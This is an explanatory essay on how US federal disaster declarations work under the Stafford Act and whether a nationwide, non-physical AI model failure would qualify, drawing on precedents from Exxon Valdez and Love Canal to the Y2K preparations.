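# US Disaster Declarations and AI Incidents That Have No Location

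## How a US disaster declaration moves from town to president

In the United States, a disaster declaration is a formal decision by the president that an event is beyond what a state and its local governments can manage, which allows the federal government to send money, staff and supplies. The president makes this decision under the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act of 1988 (the Stafford Act), and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the process and delivers most of the aid. Local government almost always responds first, the state helps next, and the governor asks the president for help only when the state's resources run short. This sequence suits hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, which cause physical damage in particular places. It is unclear whether it would also work for a failure of artificial intelligence (AI) that affects every state at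 once, damages nothing physical and gives fire chiefs and sheriffs nothing obvious to do.

Suppose that several thousand hospitals, pharmacies and county benefits offices use one company's AI model to sort incoming requests by urgency. The company releases a new version overnight, and by eight in the morning the model is putting some urgent cases at the bottom of the queue, in both Maine and Arizona. The few people who notice see only that the queue looks odd. A pharmacist calls a software supplier, and a caseworker starts rereading files by hand. No buildings are damaged, each county has perhaps a dozen people in trouble, and no county or state can switch off the faulty model. Nobody has yet called it a disaster, and it is hard to say whose job that would be.

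### Local response and the governor's declaration

In an ordinary disaster, a mayor or another local official leads the response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023). If a town's police, fire and ambulance crews run short, the town can ask its county, neighboring towns and voluntary groups such as the Red Cross for help. Many local governments already have mutual aid agreements to lend each other ambulances, fire trucks or specialists such as bridge inspectors.

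When a town can't handle a disaster alone, the state helps. Its emergency management agency coordinates the state police, public works crews and other departments. The governor can also send the National Guard, which normally answers to the governor rather than the president, to search for survivors, set up shelters or clear roads. Most incidents go no further than the state. *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reports that state and local authorities managed 28,469 incidents in fiscal year 2025. Governors issued 439 emergency or disaster declarations that year, and the president declared 61 major disasters, or roughly one for every 470 incidents.

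A governor's declaration is made under state law and is separate from any action by the president. It gives the governor emergency powers (to order evacuations, ban price gouging or buy supplies without the usual procedure), frees state money and staff, and puts the state's emergency plan into effect. Governors can also declare an emergency before a disaster strikes, to move people and equipment into position. Under FEMA's *State/Territory Declaration Guidance* (2023), a governor need not declare a state of emergency before asking for federal help, but must activate the state's emergency plan.

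The governor's declaration also allows the state to request help from other states through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. Congress approved this agreement in 1996, and all 50 states have since joined it, along with the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Guam, the US Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands. After declaring an emergency, the governor lists what the state needs, and other members decide what they can spare. The two sides sign an agreement before any crews set off. The state that received the help later reimburses the state that sent it, using federal disaster money if a presidential declaration allows. Between January 2024 and May 2025, Stienstra and colleagues report, 15,146 people went on 541 such missions to 24 states. They included police officers, search teams, medics, firefighters and public works crews. The system depends on some members being unaffected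 enough by the disaster to send help.

### Damage assessment, request and decision

If state officials think the disaster may be more than the state can handle, they ask one of FEMA's ten regional offices for a joint damage assessment. *The Declaration Process*, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains FEMA's rules for declarations, requires each assessment team to have at least one federal and one state member. Where possible, the team should also include a local official who knows where the damage is and how far it extends. The team looks at damage to public buildings, roads and homes, insurance cover, interrupted services, displaced people and casualties, and estimates costs where it can. This may take weeks. The state and FEMA then review the findings and settle any differences.

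FEMA can waive the joint damage assessment when a catastrophe is so severe that the need for aid is obvious without one, and the governor can then send a shortened request. A request for an emergency declaration, the smaller of the two kinds, does not need a damage assessment. But if a governor requests a major disaster declaration before the assessment is finished, FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared* says the first round of aid will generally cover only debris removal, emergency protective measures and grants to reduce future risk. Other aid waits until the assessment is done, except where the destruction of homes is already obvious.

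Next comes the request itself. For a major disaster it has to come from the governor. The rule in the U.S. Code's *Major Disaster Assistance Programs* (2022), part of the compiled federal statutes, is that all such requests "shall be made by the Governor of the affected State", and since 2013 the leaders of federally recognized tribes have been able to make their own. The governor must find that an effective response is beyond the state and the affected local governments, and must

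- confirm that the state emergency plan is in operation;
- estimate the damage, public and private;
- list what the state and its localities have already committed;
- estimate the federal aid they need; and
- certify that they will pay their share of the cost.

The governor must submit a request for a major disaster declaration through FEMA's regional office within 30 days of the incident. A request for an emergency declaration is due within five days of the need becoming apparent, and no later than 30 days after the incident. Meanwhile, the governor can separately ask for up to ten days of military help to clear wreckage and restore essential public services.

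FEMA's regional administrator summarizes the findings and sends them to headquarters with a recommendation. FEMA's administrator then makes a recommendation to the president. For a major disaster, FEMA considers the amount and type of damage, insurance, the state's recent disasters, the help available from other federal programs, and a per capita indicator (the dollar amount of public cost per resident above which a state is likely to need help). Neither these factors nor the recommendation binds the president, who can approve the request, refuse it, or declare an emergency when the governor requested a major disaster declaration. A governor whose request is refused can appeal once, within 30 days.

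How long this takes depends a good deal on who is president. In Donald Trump's second term, the average wait between request and approval was a month and a half, according to an analysis of FEMA data in the Associated Press' *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid and denying Democratic states* (2026). It was about three weeks in his first term and under Joe Biden, and less than two weeks under the four presidents before them. Including the weeks of damage assessment, the total often passed two months. Trump had approved 80 percent of requests from Republican governors and about 60 percent from Democratic ones. The White House denies that politics plays any part and attributes the delays to more thorough review. These figures cover only major disasters, so they probably overstate the wait for an emergency declaration, which needs less paperwork and can come before the event, as Puerto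 Rico's did two days before Hurricane Maria made landfall in 2017. Even so, a process that can take two months suits rebuilding a road better than responding to a software fault that may last only days.

### What each declaration releases

The two kinds of declaration differ in what they can cover. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* defines an emergency as "any occasion or instance" on which, in the president's judgment, states and localities need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health and safety, or prevent a catastrophe or make one less likely. The definition of a major disaster is much narrower. It covers a "natural catastrophe", with examples running from hurricanes to drought, or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", and the damage must be severe enough to warrant the larger package of aid. Until Congress rewrote this definition in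 1988, it also included any "other catastrophe". Under the current definitions, an AI failure could count as an emergency in itself, but it could count as a major disaster only if it caused a fire, flood, or explosion, for instance if a faulty control system opened the gates of a dam and flooded the valley below.

That matters because most of the money comes with the major disaster declaration.

| | Emergency declaration | Major disaster declaration |
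|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A governor or tribal leader; in limited cases the president alone | A governor or tribal leader only |
| Aid to governments and some nonprofits | Debris removal and emergency protective measures | The same, plus permanent repair of roads, public buildings, utilities and parks |
| Aid to households | Help with housing and other needs (rare in practice), crisis counseling | The same, plus unemployment aid, legal services, case management and food assistance |
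| Grants to reduce future risk | None | Available |
| Federal share of public costs | At least 75 percent | 75 percent as a rule; up to 90 percent in extraordinary disasters, and up to 100 percent for emergency work in the first days |

The president can declare an emergency alone under Section 501(b) when the responsibility is primarily federal. The state pays none of the housing aid to households and a quarter of the aid for their other needs.

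An emergency declaration is more useful for a non-physical failure than it looks in the table. Under the U.S. Code, it lets the president direct any federal agency to support state and local efforts with people, equipment and technical advice. Federal staff can help issue warnings, spread health and safety information and distribute medicine and food. For hospitals that have lost a scheduling system, this kind of support helps more than a rebuilding grant. In practice, FEMA keeps these declarations small. Many cover only emergency protective measures, and help typically comes as federal staff and supplies rather than money. People who lose income also can't get disaster unemployment aid, which comes only with a major disaster declaration.

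Total assistance for a single emergency is limited to $5 million, or $100,000 per state if one emergency covered all fifty. The president can exceed this limit by determining that the emergency still requires immediate assistance, that there is a continuing and immediate risk to lives, property, public health or safety, and that the necessary help will not otherwise arrive in time. The president must then report to Congress on what the emergency requires and propose legislation if necessary. Because the president makes all these findings, the limit seems to trigger a report more than it restricts spending.

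### When and where the aid applies

After a declaration, the governor and FEMA sign an agreement that sets the terms of the aid. No federal money is paid out until they have signed, with narrow exceptions for urgent services and housing. One of the terms is the incident period, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as "the time interval during which the disaster-causing incident occurs". Federal aid can cover only damage or hardship that results from the incident during that interval, or measures taken in anticipation of it. The dates are usually easier to determine for a storm than for a faulty model. The model's incident period might begin when the company releases the update, when the first patient misses an appointment, or when someone connects the two.

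A declaration also has a geographic boundary. FEMA publishes a list of designated areas, usually counties, and the aid can differ from one area to the next. For example, after a winter storm in Delaware in February 2026, the governor asked in March for help with public costs in all three of the state's counties, according to Stienstra and colleagues. The damage assessment put those costs at $10.58 per resident in Sussex County, $6.54 in Kent and 50 cents in New Castle. On May 29 the president declared a major disaster that covered Sussex and Kent but not New Castle. A governor can ask FEMA to add areas, with assessments to justify them, within 30 days of the declaration or the end of the incident, whichever is later.

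In the designated areas, a federal coordinating officer works with a counterpart the governor appoints. FEMA does some of the work itself and assigns the rest to other agencies through work orders called mission assignments. Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 1,017 mission assignments for Hurricane Helene by August 2025. They included debris removal by the Army Corps of Engineers and water testing by the Environmental Protection Agency.

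### Why the process starts locally

The practical argument for this design is that the people closest to an incident know the most about it and can get there soonest. A county road crew, for example, knows which bridge always floods. FEMA wants a local official on the damage assessment team for the same reason.

There is also a constitutional argument for having the governor ask first. Emergency powers over people and property belong mostly to the states, which delegate some of them to counties and cities, and the governor commands the state's National Guard unless the president calls it into federal service. Requiring a request keeps federal officials from taking over a state's response uninvited. It also makes the governor responsible for judging that the state has reached its limit, so voters know whom to blame if that judgment is wrong.

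Federal disaster aid is meant to supplement state and local spending, and the cost share and the requirement to show need are meant to keep it from replacing that spending. How well this works depends on what states can do, which varies widely. When the GAO reviewed selected states' assessments of their own readiness, the share of response targets each state could meet ranged from 12 to 90 percent. FEMA's administrator and others are now pushing for states to take on more responsibility, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026).

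All these arguments are good for a flood, but they depend on some facts about floods that are nearly always true, so people have little reason to state them.

### Six assumptions behind the sequence

1. The incident has a place. Assessors have somewhere to go, and FEMA has an area to designate.
2. Someone local detects it, and does so quickly. The 30 days for a request run from the incident itself, and a governor who wants an extension has to ask for it within the same 30 days.
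3. Local responders can act on it. They have the skills, the equipment and the legal authority to do something useful before anyone else arrives.
4. Officials can count the damage, and can put enough of it into dollars to support a request.
5. Unaffected neighbors can lend help, whether they are the next town or a state on the other side of the country.
6. One governor can say that the state is overwhelmed, from what that state's own officials can see.

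The law fixes some of these assumptions much more firmly than others. By statute, a major disaster declaration requires damage and a governor's request. The joint damage assessment is required only by regulation, and FEMA can waive it. No rule requires that a local official discover the incident or that the neighbors be unharmed, but the procedure works badly otherwise. A waiver or some improvisation may be enough for an event that breaks one assumption, but probably not for one that breaks several at once.

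A non-geographic AI incident is an AI failure or misuse whose effects appear in many places at once and whose cause lies in none of them. In its pure form, like the faulty update at the hospitals and benefits offices, it strains all six. The affected area is the whole country, which doesn't help officials decide where to send responders. Each county sees too few odd cases for them to stand out, so the pattern may be visible only to someone who can look across many states, most likely the company itself. Local crews cannot repair the model. The losses are late treatments, wrong decisions and staff hours, which can't be photographed and are hard to price. Neighboring states have the same trouble at the same time and need their own people at home. Every governor may truthfully report that their state is coping, even when the total harm is larger than that of many declared disasters. Real cases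 will often be less pure. If only one state's courts use a model, the effects of its failure are confined to that state, even though the cause is somewhere else.

The assumption about local responders combines two kinds of work that ordinary disasters rarely separate. Source response is work to stop an incident at its cause, such as capping an oil well or withdrawing a faulty model. Consequence management is work to limit the effects on people and services, whatever the cause. The response to a hurricane is all consequence management because nobody can stop the storm. At a house fire, the same crew does both jobs, putting out the flames and getting the family to safety. With the faulty update, different people have to do them. A county emergency manager can help a hospital go back to telephones and paper, find the patients whose referrals went astray and ask the state for extra staff, and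 a declaration could bring federal help with all of that. The company has to withdraw the model, but no step between the town and the president includes an order to the company.

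## The Exxon Valdez spill and disasters the law leaves out

On March 24, 1989, the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef about 25 miles from the Alaskan port of Valdez. It spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, and some of it eventually reached the Gulf of Alaska. The accident had a location, an obvious cause and plenty of visible damage, so it suited the bottom-up sequence far better than a faulty AI model would. The state asked for a declaration before the end of March, and President George H. W. Bush refused.

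The mayor of Valdez, John Devens, later explained the refusal to a House subcommittee by saying that a declaration was "not given on a manmade disaster, only on a natural disaster", so federal officials "did not see that FEMA could come in". The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), a history of events that drew federal help without a declaration, quotes his testimony. The rule Devens described applies to major disaster declarations. But according to the same history, Bush turned down a request for an emergency declaration, and the definition of an emergency does not distinguish between natural and man-made events.

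Someone in Washington may have confused the two, or the explanation may have been simplified before it reached Valdez. A better reason for refusing was that federal help had already arrived. The Coast Guard was coordinating the response under a separate system of federal command for oil spills, and Exxon was working on the cleanup. In a fact sheet, the White House counted almost 400 Coast Guard personnel at the scene, with ships, aircraft and helicopters, and announced that Transportation Secretary Samuel Skinner would mobilize other departments as needed. Under federal regulations that FEMA published ten months after the spill, the agency recommends an emergency declaration only when all other resources and authorities are inadequate.

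Even so, the law would have let Bush approve the request. Two decades later, as oil from another spill approached the Gulf Coast, the Congressional Research Service (2010) noted that an emergency declaration might seem particularly apt, since its purpose is to lessen the impact of something that has not fully happened yet. Bush's refusal also left Valdez without a federal coordinating officer, because FEMA appoints one only after a declaration. The response to the oil had a federal lead, but FEMA's only part in coordinating it was a seat on the National Response Team, a group of federal agencies.

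### How the definitions changed in 1988

The rule Devens described did not exist for either kind of declaration fifteen years before the spill. The Disaster Relief Act of 1974, which Congress later amended and renamed the Stafford Act, defined emergencies and major disasters with the same list of events, which included hurricanes and explosions and ended with "or other catastrophe". The two definitions differed in how severe the event had to be. President Jimmy Carter used the broad wording at least twice for events that were clearly not natural.

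The first was Love Canal, a chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. In the 1950s its owner covered the dump with earth and sold the land, and about 100 homes and a school were built on it. After record rainfall in 1978, waste drums surfaced and pools of chemicals appeared in yards, basements and school grounds. The chemicals were linked to birth defects and high rates of miscarriage. Carter declared an emergency on August 7, the same day the governor told residents that the state would buy their homes.

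The second was the Mariel boatlift. In April 1980 Fidel Castro opened the Cuban port of Mariel to people who wanted to leave, and thousands of boats, many of them overloaded, carried them to Florida. FEMA set up a federal processing center with help from the military, and Carter declared an emergency on May 6. The boatlift is an early example of an emergency declaration for something close to an administrative overload. There was very little physical damage, and the pressing problem was the number of people who needed rescue, shelter and immigration processing.

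Both decisions were controversial. At a Senate hearing on amending the 1974 act, FEMA's general counsel had to defend using disaster law for refugees when Congress had just passed a refugee law. Lowell Dodge of the GAO testified that the existing act was "not entirely clear" about catastrophes that were not natural. He supported a bill that would limit major disaster declarations to natural catastrophes but let the president declare an emergency for any type of catastrophe, which the GAO understood to include "social, economic, or other manmade phenomena".

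The amendments of 1988 followed much the same plan, although Congress kept an exception for fires, floods and explosions.

| | 1974 definition | Definition since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A listed event "or other catastrophe" that requires federal emergency assistance | "Any occasion or instance" for which the president determines that federal assistance is needed |
| Major disaster | A listed event "or other catastrophe" that causes severe enough damage | "Any natural catastrophe", or any fire, flood or explosion "regardless of cause", that causes severe enough damage |

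Carter declared emergencies for Love Canal and the Mariel boatlift, not major disasters, so a president could still do the same for either event today. But Congress removed the option of declaring a major disaster for such events, which would release more aid. Presidents have been able to treat COVID-19 as a "natural catastrophe", although the definition's examples include no diseases. It would be hard to read the term as covering a software update.

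A White House that wanted to refuse a governor's request for an emergency declaration after an AI failure could still cite the law's history. *Stafford Act and Selected Federal Recovery Programs for Civil Unrest* (Lindsay, Horn and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Senate report on the 1988 bill, which says that Congress designed the law to "only respond to natural catastrophes" and not to the results of "social, economic, or political activity". The GAO had understood nearly the opposite. The most likely way to reconcile the two is to read the Senate report as a comment on major disasters, not emergencies. The governor could also cite the text of the law, where the phrase "any occasion or instance" is very broad.

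Disaster declarations for attacks and accidents since then have depended heavily on the physical form of the harm. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing was an explosion, so it received an emergency declaration and then a major disaster declaration. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2023) notes that a mass shooting or a chemical gas attack might not qualify as a major disaster, however many people it killed. When Michigan requested a major disaster declaration for Flint's contaminated water supply, FEMA turned it down, and President Barack Obama declared an emergency instead. Flint is probably the most encouraging precedent for an AI failure that harms people without causing a fire or flood.

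### Requests that presidents refused anyway

Fitting the definition does not guarantee a declaration. In the summer of 1980, a heat wave and drought spread across twelve states, from Texas to Georgia and as far north as Illinois, and more than a thousand people died. Heat is one of the closest natural equivalents to an AI failure with effects scattered over many states, because it kills people one at a time, mostly indoors, and leaves buildings standing. Missouri asked for a major disaster declaration, but Carter refused, even though the 1974 definition was still in force and its list of disasters included drought and ended with "other catastrophe."

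Without declaring a disaster, Carter directed federal aid to the affected areas on July 15 and expanded it ten days later. The Community Services Administration, which ran antipoverty programs, paid for transportation to cooling centers, fans, air conditioners, and utility bills. The Department of Agriculture helped farmers. Carter put FEMA's director in charge of coordinating the federal response and urged governors to get utility payments deferred, because poor and elderly people were afraid to run their air conditioners. He could do this because other agencies had programs that happened to suit the problem. The Congressional Research Service reports that extreme heat has historically not received Stafford Act declarations.

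A later refusal is harder to explain by the type of event, because the definition of a major disaster by then covered any explosion "regardless of cause". On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded minutes after taking off from New York and crashed into the sea off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators eventually traced the explosion to fuel vapor in a wing tank. President Bill Clinton sent FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, to New York as his personal representative, and FEMA helped the crash investigators with briefings, translators and security for the victims' families. In December the state requested a major disaster declaration, but Clinton refused.

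He may have had good reasons. The request came five months after the crash, past the normal 30-day limit, and an explosion over the ocean damages few public buildings. But the definition gave him no reason to refuse, because an explosion had plainly happened. The president still had to judge whether the damage was severe enough. Emergencies are defined more broadly, but presidents can refuse those requests too. Florida's governor had one refused after the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The Associated Press also found a gap between approval rates for Republican and Democratic governors, although the same definitions applied to both.

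### How FEMA counts the damage

If an event does fit the definition of a major disaster, FEMA must advise the president on whether the damage is more than the state can handle. For aid to governments, it relies heavily on the per capita indicator. FEMA multiplies the indicator by the state's population at the last decennial census and compares the result with the estimated cost of public assistance, which usually comes from the joint damage assessment. A state whose costs exceed that result has a strong case.

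FEMA began using the indicator in 1986, at $1 per resident. FEMA's *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020), a proposal to raise it, explains that $1 seemed a reasonable share of the average American's annual income, then about $11,700, and was also close to 0.1 percent of states' general fund spending. FEMA did not change the figure until 1999, when average income had more than doubled, and has since adjusted it only for inflation. The indicator is $2.01 for disasters from October 1, 2026, according to PRIA's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), a summary of recent federal notices. FEMA also sets a minimum of $1 million in public damage per disaster, which it has never raised.

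FEMA counts only the costs that its aid to governments and certain nonprofits could pay for: debris removal, emergency protective measures and permanent repairs. Deaths, lost wages, private companies' losses and cancers diagnosed two months late add nothing to the total, except for any public money spent responding to them. FEMA also subtracts any insurance that the public bodies have or should have had.

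An AI failure would leave no debris and little or nothing to repair, so nearly all of the eligible costs would be for emergency protective measures. Extra ambulance dispatchers would probably count. It is less clear whether FEMA would accept the cost of caseworkers rereading six weeks of benefit applications. A for-profit pharmacy chain's overtime would not count.

### A $500 million failure that passes nowhere

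Suppose an AI failure causes $1.50 of eligible public spending per resident in every state, which is a generous assumption. The table compares each state's total cost with the amount it would need under the $2.01 indicator.

| | Population, 2020 census | Cost at $1.50 per resident | Cost needed to reach the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 576,851 | $0.87 million | $1.16 million |
| California | 39,538,223 | $59.3 million | $79.5 million |
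| All 50 states | about 331 million | about $496 million | No national figure exists |

The country would spend roughly $500 million without any state reaching the indicator, because FEMA compares each state's costs with that state's population and never adds the states' costs together. A flood that cost Wyoming $1.2 million and affected no other state would reach it, at less than one four-hundredth of the cost. An evenly spread failure could cost the states up to about $665 million in total before any of them reached the indicator.

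This approach is defensible because the indicator is supposed to show whether a state can pay its own bill, and any state can pay $1.50 per resident. In its 2020 proposal, FEMA said the indicator was already so low that the agency might recommend declarations for incidents well within a state's means. In May 2026 a presidential council reviewing FEMA recommended raising the figure to $2.99, according to Baker Donelson's *FEMA Review Council's Final Report Fuels Legislative Momentum for the FEMA Act*. If states needed only money from a declaration, the $500 million example would not be much of a problem. It becomes one when every state is short of the same few specialists in the same week and cannot borrow them from a neighbor, a shortage the indicator doesn't measure.

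FEMA also considers extraordinary local damage in a state whose overall costs are low, especially where critical facilities are involved. It gives a state credit for steps it took beforehand to reduce the damage. The local factor helps when damage is concentrated, but in the example above it is spread out.

A separate countywide indicator helps determine which counties a declaration covers. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Countywide Per Capita Impact Indicator* (2025) set it at $4.86 per person for incidents in the year starting October 2025. The outcome of Delaware's winter storm is consistent with that threshold, since the two counties above it got aid and the third did not. The indicator has since risen to $5.03.

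The factors for aid to households fit AI failures better. A state can report deaths and injuries, lost jobs, and disruptions of more than 72 hours to hospitals, police, social services or child care. A week of misdirected hospital referrals would fit on that list. However, FEMA first considers the state's ability to raise revenue and uninsured losses of homes and personal property, and it considers the other factors only if the need is still unclear. An AI failure might cause no uninsured property losses.

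None of this binds the president. FEMA found that 494 of the 589 major disasters declared between 2005 and 2014 had costs above the state's indicator, so the other 95 were declared without exceeding it. The legal definition of a major disaster leaves the severity of the damage to the president's judgment, but it gives much less freedom over the kind of event because it lists which ones can qualify. A president who wanted to help after the $500 million failure could ignore the indicator, but could not declare a major disaster without a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion.

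Lindsay and colleagues found that presidents had approved only one request for a major disaster declaration after civil unrest, for California in 1992, when riots followed the acquittal of the police officers who had beaten Rodney King. The reasons given for later refusals were that the definition of a major disaster does not mention civil unrest and that the damage generally fell below the cost threshold. A governor who requested a declaration after a purely digital failure could expect a refusal on very similar grounds.

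### Which AI incidents could qualify

A fire, flood or explosion caused by AI could qualify as a major disaster if the damage was severe enough. Grid software might start a wildfire by restoring power to a fallen line, or a faulty control system might let pressure build up in a chemical plant until a tank exploded. But the aid would cover only damage from the fire or explosion. If a faulty model caused an explosion at a plant in Texas and also delayed ambulances in thirty other states, a declaration for the explosion would help the area around the plant but not the people waiting for ambulances elsewhere.

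An epidemic started with the help of AI would be harder to classify. It would spread much like a natural one, and a president could cite COVID-19 as a precedent, but the release would be deliberate. The federal government responded without a declaration to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, so that case doesn't settle the question.

Almost all other AI incidents could qualify only as emergencies, including hospital queues put in the wrong order, benefits wrongly stopped, and AI-run fraud on a scale that overwhelms the police. The governor would not need to reach the per capita indicator, but would still have to find that the response was beyond the capabilities of the state and its localities. FEMA would still ask whether another federal authority could deal with the problem, as the Coast Guard was already doing in Alaska. There is no obvious equivalent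 to the Coast Guard for a model that fails in hospitals and benefits offices. That ought to make an emergency declaration easier to justify than it was in 1989, unless the failure also counts as a cyber incident and falls under the arrangements for those.

An emergency declaration, the smaller of the two, would leave some of those harmed with little help. Under a major disaster declaration, the Small Business Administration (SBA) offers disaster loans to businesses, homeowners, renters and nonprofits. Under an emergency declaration, the Congressional Research Service notes, typically only private nonprofits can borrow. An independent pharmacy that lost a month's sales because of the faulty model would need the SBA to make its own separate declaration, as it has sometimes done after riots.

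## Preparing for the Year 2000 computer problem

In the late 1990s, US officials had to prepare for a software fault that could affect every state on the same night. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000, they might treat "00" as 1900. Some would stop working, and others would keep running with the wrong date. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes a city that found the fault in its fuel pumps, which checked how long ago each driver had last used a fuel card. Without a repair, the pumps could have stopped dispensing fuel to all city vehicles, including police cars.

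Programmers understood the fault and everyone knew the date, but nobody knew which systems would fail or where. John Koskinen, who coordinated the federal effort, told senators in October 1998 that a hurricane or blizzard causes one localized problem, while the Year 2000 problem (Y2K) might cause several failures at about the same time in different places. His testimony is printed in the same committee's *Emergency Planning for the Year 2000* (1999). In his worst case, a town would lose its power plant, water treatment and transit together while other towns had similar trouble, which could leave few unaffected neighbors to help.

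### The president's council and FEMA

President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, with Koskinen as chairman and members from 35 agencies. The council divided government and the economy into 34 sectors and worked with trade associations in each. It had no power to make companies repair their systems or even report their progress. Many companies kept quiet because their lawyers feared lawsuits, so in October 1998 Congress limited the liability of those that shared information in good faith.

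FEMA chaired the council's working group on emergency services. One of its first jobs was to find out whether fire, police and ambulance services could still answer calls themselves. GAO (1999) reported that FEMA and a 911 association had surveyed 4,300 emergency call centers, but only 18 percent had replied by April 1999. Of those, only 16 percent, or about 120 centers, said their systems were ready, although most of the others expected to be ready in time.

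State emergency agencies were more forthcoming, but many had not planned for failure. Kay Goss, FEMA's preparedness chief, reported in *Are you Ready for Y2K?* (1998) that 46 states had answered a FEMA survey and only one said its most critical systems were fully ready. States had done very little contingency planning, and some expected successful repairs to make it unnecessary. Many had no plans to help or fund their local governments. Several complained that too many federal bodies and other groups were asking them for the same information. In January 1999 many states still had no plan specific to Y2K and meant to rely on repairs or their ordinary emergency plans, according to Nextgov's *FEMA Embarks on Y2K Roadshow* (1999).

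FEMA also relied largely on ordinary plans, so doing so was not unreasonable. It wrote a Y2K supplement to the Federal Response Plan, which then determined which agency would provide each kind of disaster help. The supplement was to have an annex for each of the plan's 12 kinds of help, from transportation to energy. FEMA also held regional workshops and exercises and wrote a course for state and local emergency managers.

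These preparations were all consequence management. The Senate committee noted that FEMA had no authority to deal with the causes of Y2K failures or to help anyone fix software. FEMA could respond to the physical consequences if the president declared an emergency. Requests for technical help would go to the industry and government contacts the council had set up. The owner of each system, such as a bank, a water company or a county, was responsible for dealing with the source of a failure.

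### Legal advice on declarations

FEMA (1999) told the White House and its budget office in a March memorandum that a Y2K failure would normally qualify only as an emergency under the 1988 definitions, and that the agency could not pay anyone to rebuild a computer system. FEMA was working with all the states on the criteria it would use to recommend a declaration.

FEMA's lawyers saw little use for a Section 501(b) declaration, which needs no request from a governor. They thought it would probably apply only to property that the federal government owned or leased. If lawyers today read the section the same way, a president could not use it for a private company's AI model that failed in private hospitals.

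They read the spending limit more generously, treating each state's emergency as a separate one with its own $5 million limit. Declarations for all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and Guam could therefore release $270 million before the president had to report to Congress.

The states may have expected more than the law allowed. Ellen Gordon, president of the association of state emergency directors, told the Senate committee that whether a Y2K failure counted as an emergency or a disaster would depend on its magnitude, but under the 1988 definitions the classification depended first on the kind of event. Nobody had to resolve the disagreement, because Clinton issued no declaration for Y2K. The Congressional Research Service includes the preparations in its history of federal work done without a declaration.

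### If every state asked at once

Koskinen told the senators that the administration was reviewing its emergency arrangements to make sure it could handle "multiple requests for the same resources". Gordon warned that states might be unable to help each other if all of them were badly affected. Fewer than half the states then belonged to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. One state emergency manager told committee staff that he would hesitate to send resources elsewhere because he did not know what his own state would need. States could therefore have withheld help from each other even if most of them turned out to be fine.

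The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, asked FEMA in writing how it would rank requests if many states needed help. Lacy Suiter, who ran FEMA's disaster response, replied that a group of senior officials from the agencies in the Federal Response Plan would settle any conflicts that FEMA's regions could not. He did not say how the group would choose between states.

At the hearing, Suiter also said that arrangements were in place to position staff and equipment in advance, but in his written answers he said FEMA had no such plans because nobody could tell where the equipment would be needed. Some of the competition might have come from abroad. According to DVIDS, the military's media service, a single Defense Department office would handle Y2K requests from both FEMA and the State Department.

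FEMA had tested the system for reporting failures several times, but never with all fifty states reporting at once. A few days after the date change, Suiter said that this "would have jammed it", though he had thought it unlikely. The designers expected states and FEMA's regional offices to deal with most problems before they reached Washington. That is a sensible way to handle many separate local failures, but it could hide a fault that becomes obvious only when someone adds up small reports from every state. Washington did not have to ration help among all the states until COVID-19.

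### The night and the bill

From December 28 to January 4, emergency operations centers were open in all 50 states and five territories, with FEMA staff in each, Suiter said in *Y2K After Action* (2000), an online talk on January 5. A team at FEMA headquarters stood ready to arrange mutual aid between states. Emergency managers across the country had never before been on duty together for a single expected hazard, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

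Reports went to a national Information Coordination Center, where about 200 staff worked around the clock from December 30 to January 3, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). The center assumed that each sector was working normally, or "green", unless someone reported a problem serious enough to change its rating to yellow or red. Officials had some warning from abroad, because midnight reached New Zealand about 17 hours before the US East Coast.

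Very little happened. The most serious failure may have been in a military intelligence satellite system, whose ground station had trouble soon after midnight Greenwich time. Medicare payments worth $50 million arrived a day late. Seven nuclear power plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked by hand until January 19. FEMA found that one of its systems could send reservists out but not call them back. The police department in Richland, Mississippi, sent hundreds of incorrect letters demanding traffic fines, some of which people had already paid.

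These examples come mostly from the committee's final report, which drew on news services and other sources. The committee could not check every case or confirm that Y2K had caused it. It also thought the full number of failures would never become public, because companies and governments had no incentive to report them. Thirty-two countries listed no incidents on an international website for Y2K reports, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries.

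The Commerce Department estimated the cost to US government and business at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent roughly $8.5 billion. The consulting firm Gartner estimated the US total at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion.

### Did the preparation work, or was the risk overstated?

Koskinen argued in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet night showed how well the repairs had worked. The best evidence for this is that the fault caused trouble where nobody had fixed it. Some shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their credit card software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had missed an upgrade could not open its accounts.

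The sceptics could point out that there was little disruption abroad, even in countries that had done much less. Most analysts agreed that the United States had spent more per person than Italy, Spain or Russia. Experts had also greatly overestimated how many of the chips built into equipment would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests pointed to 0.001 percent. Five days into the new year, an emergency manager told Suiter that some people were already saying companies had invented the whole problem to sell their products.

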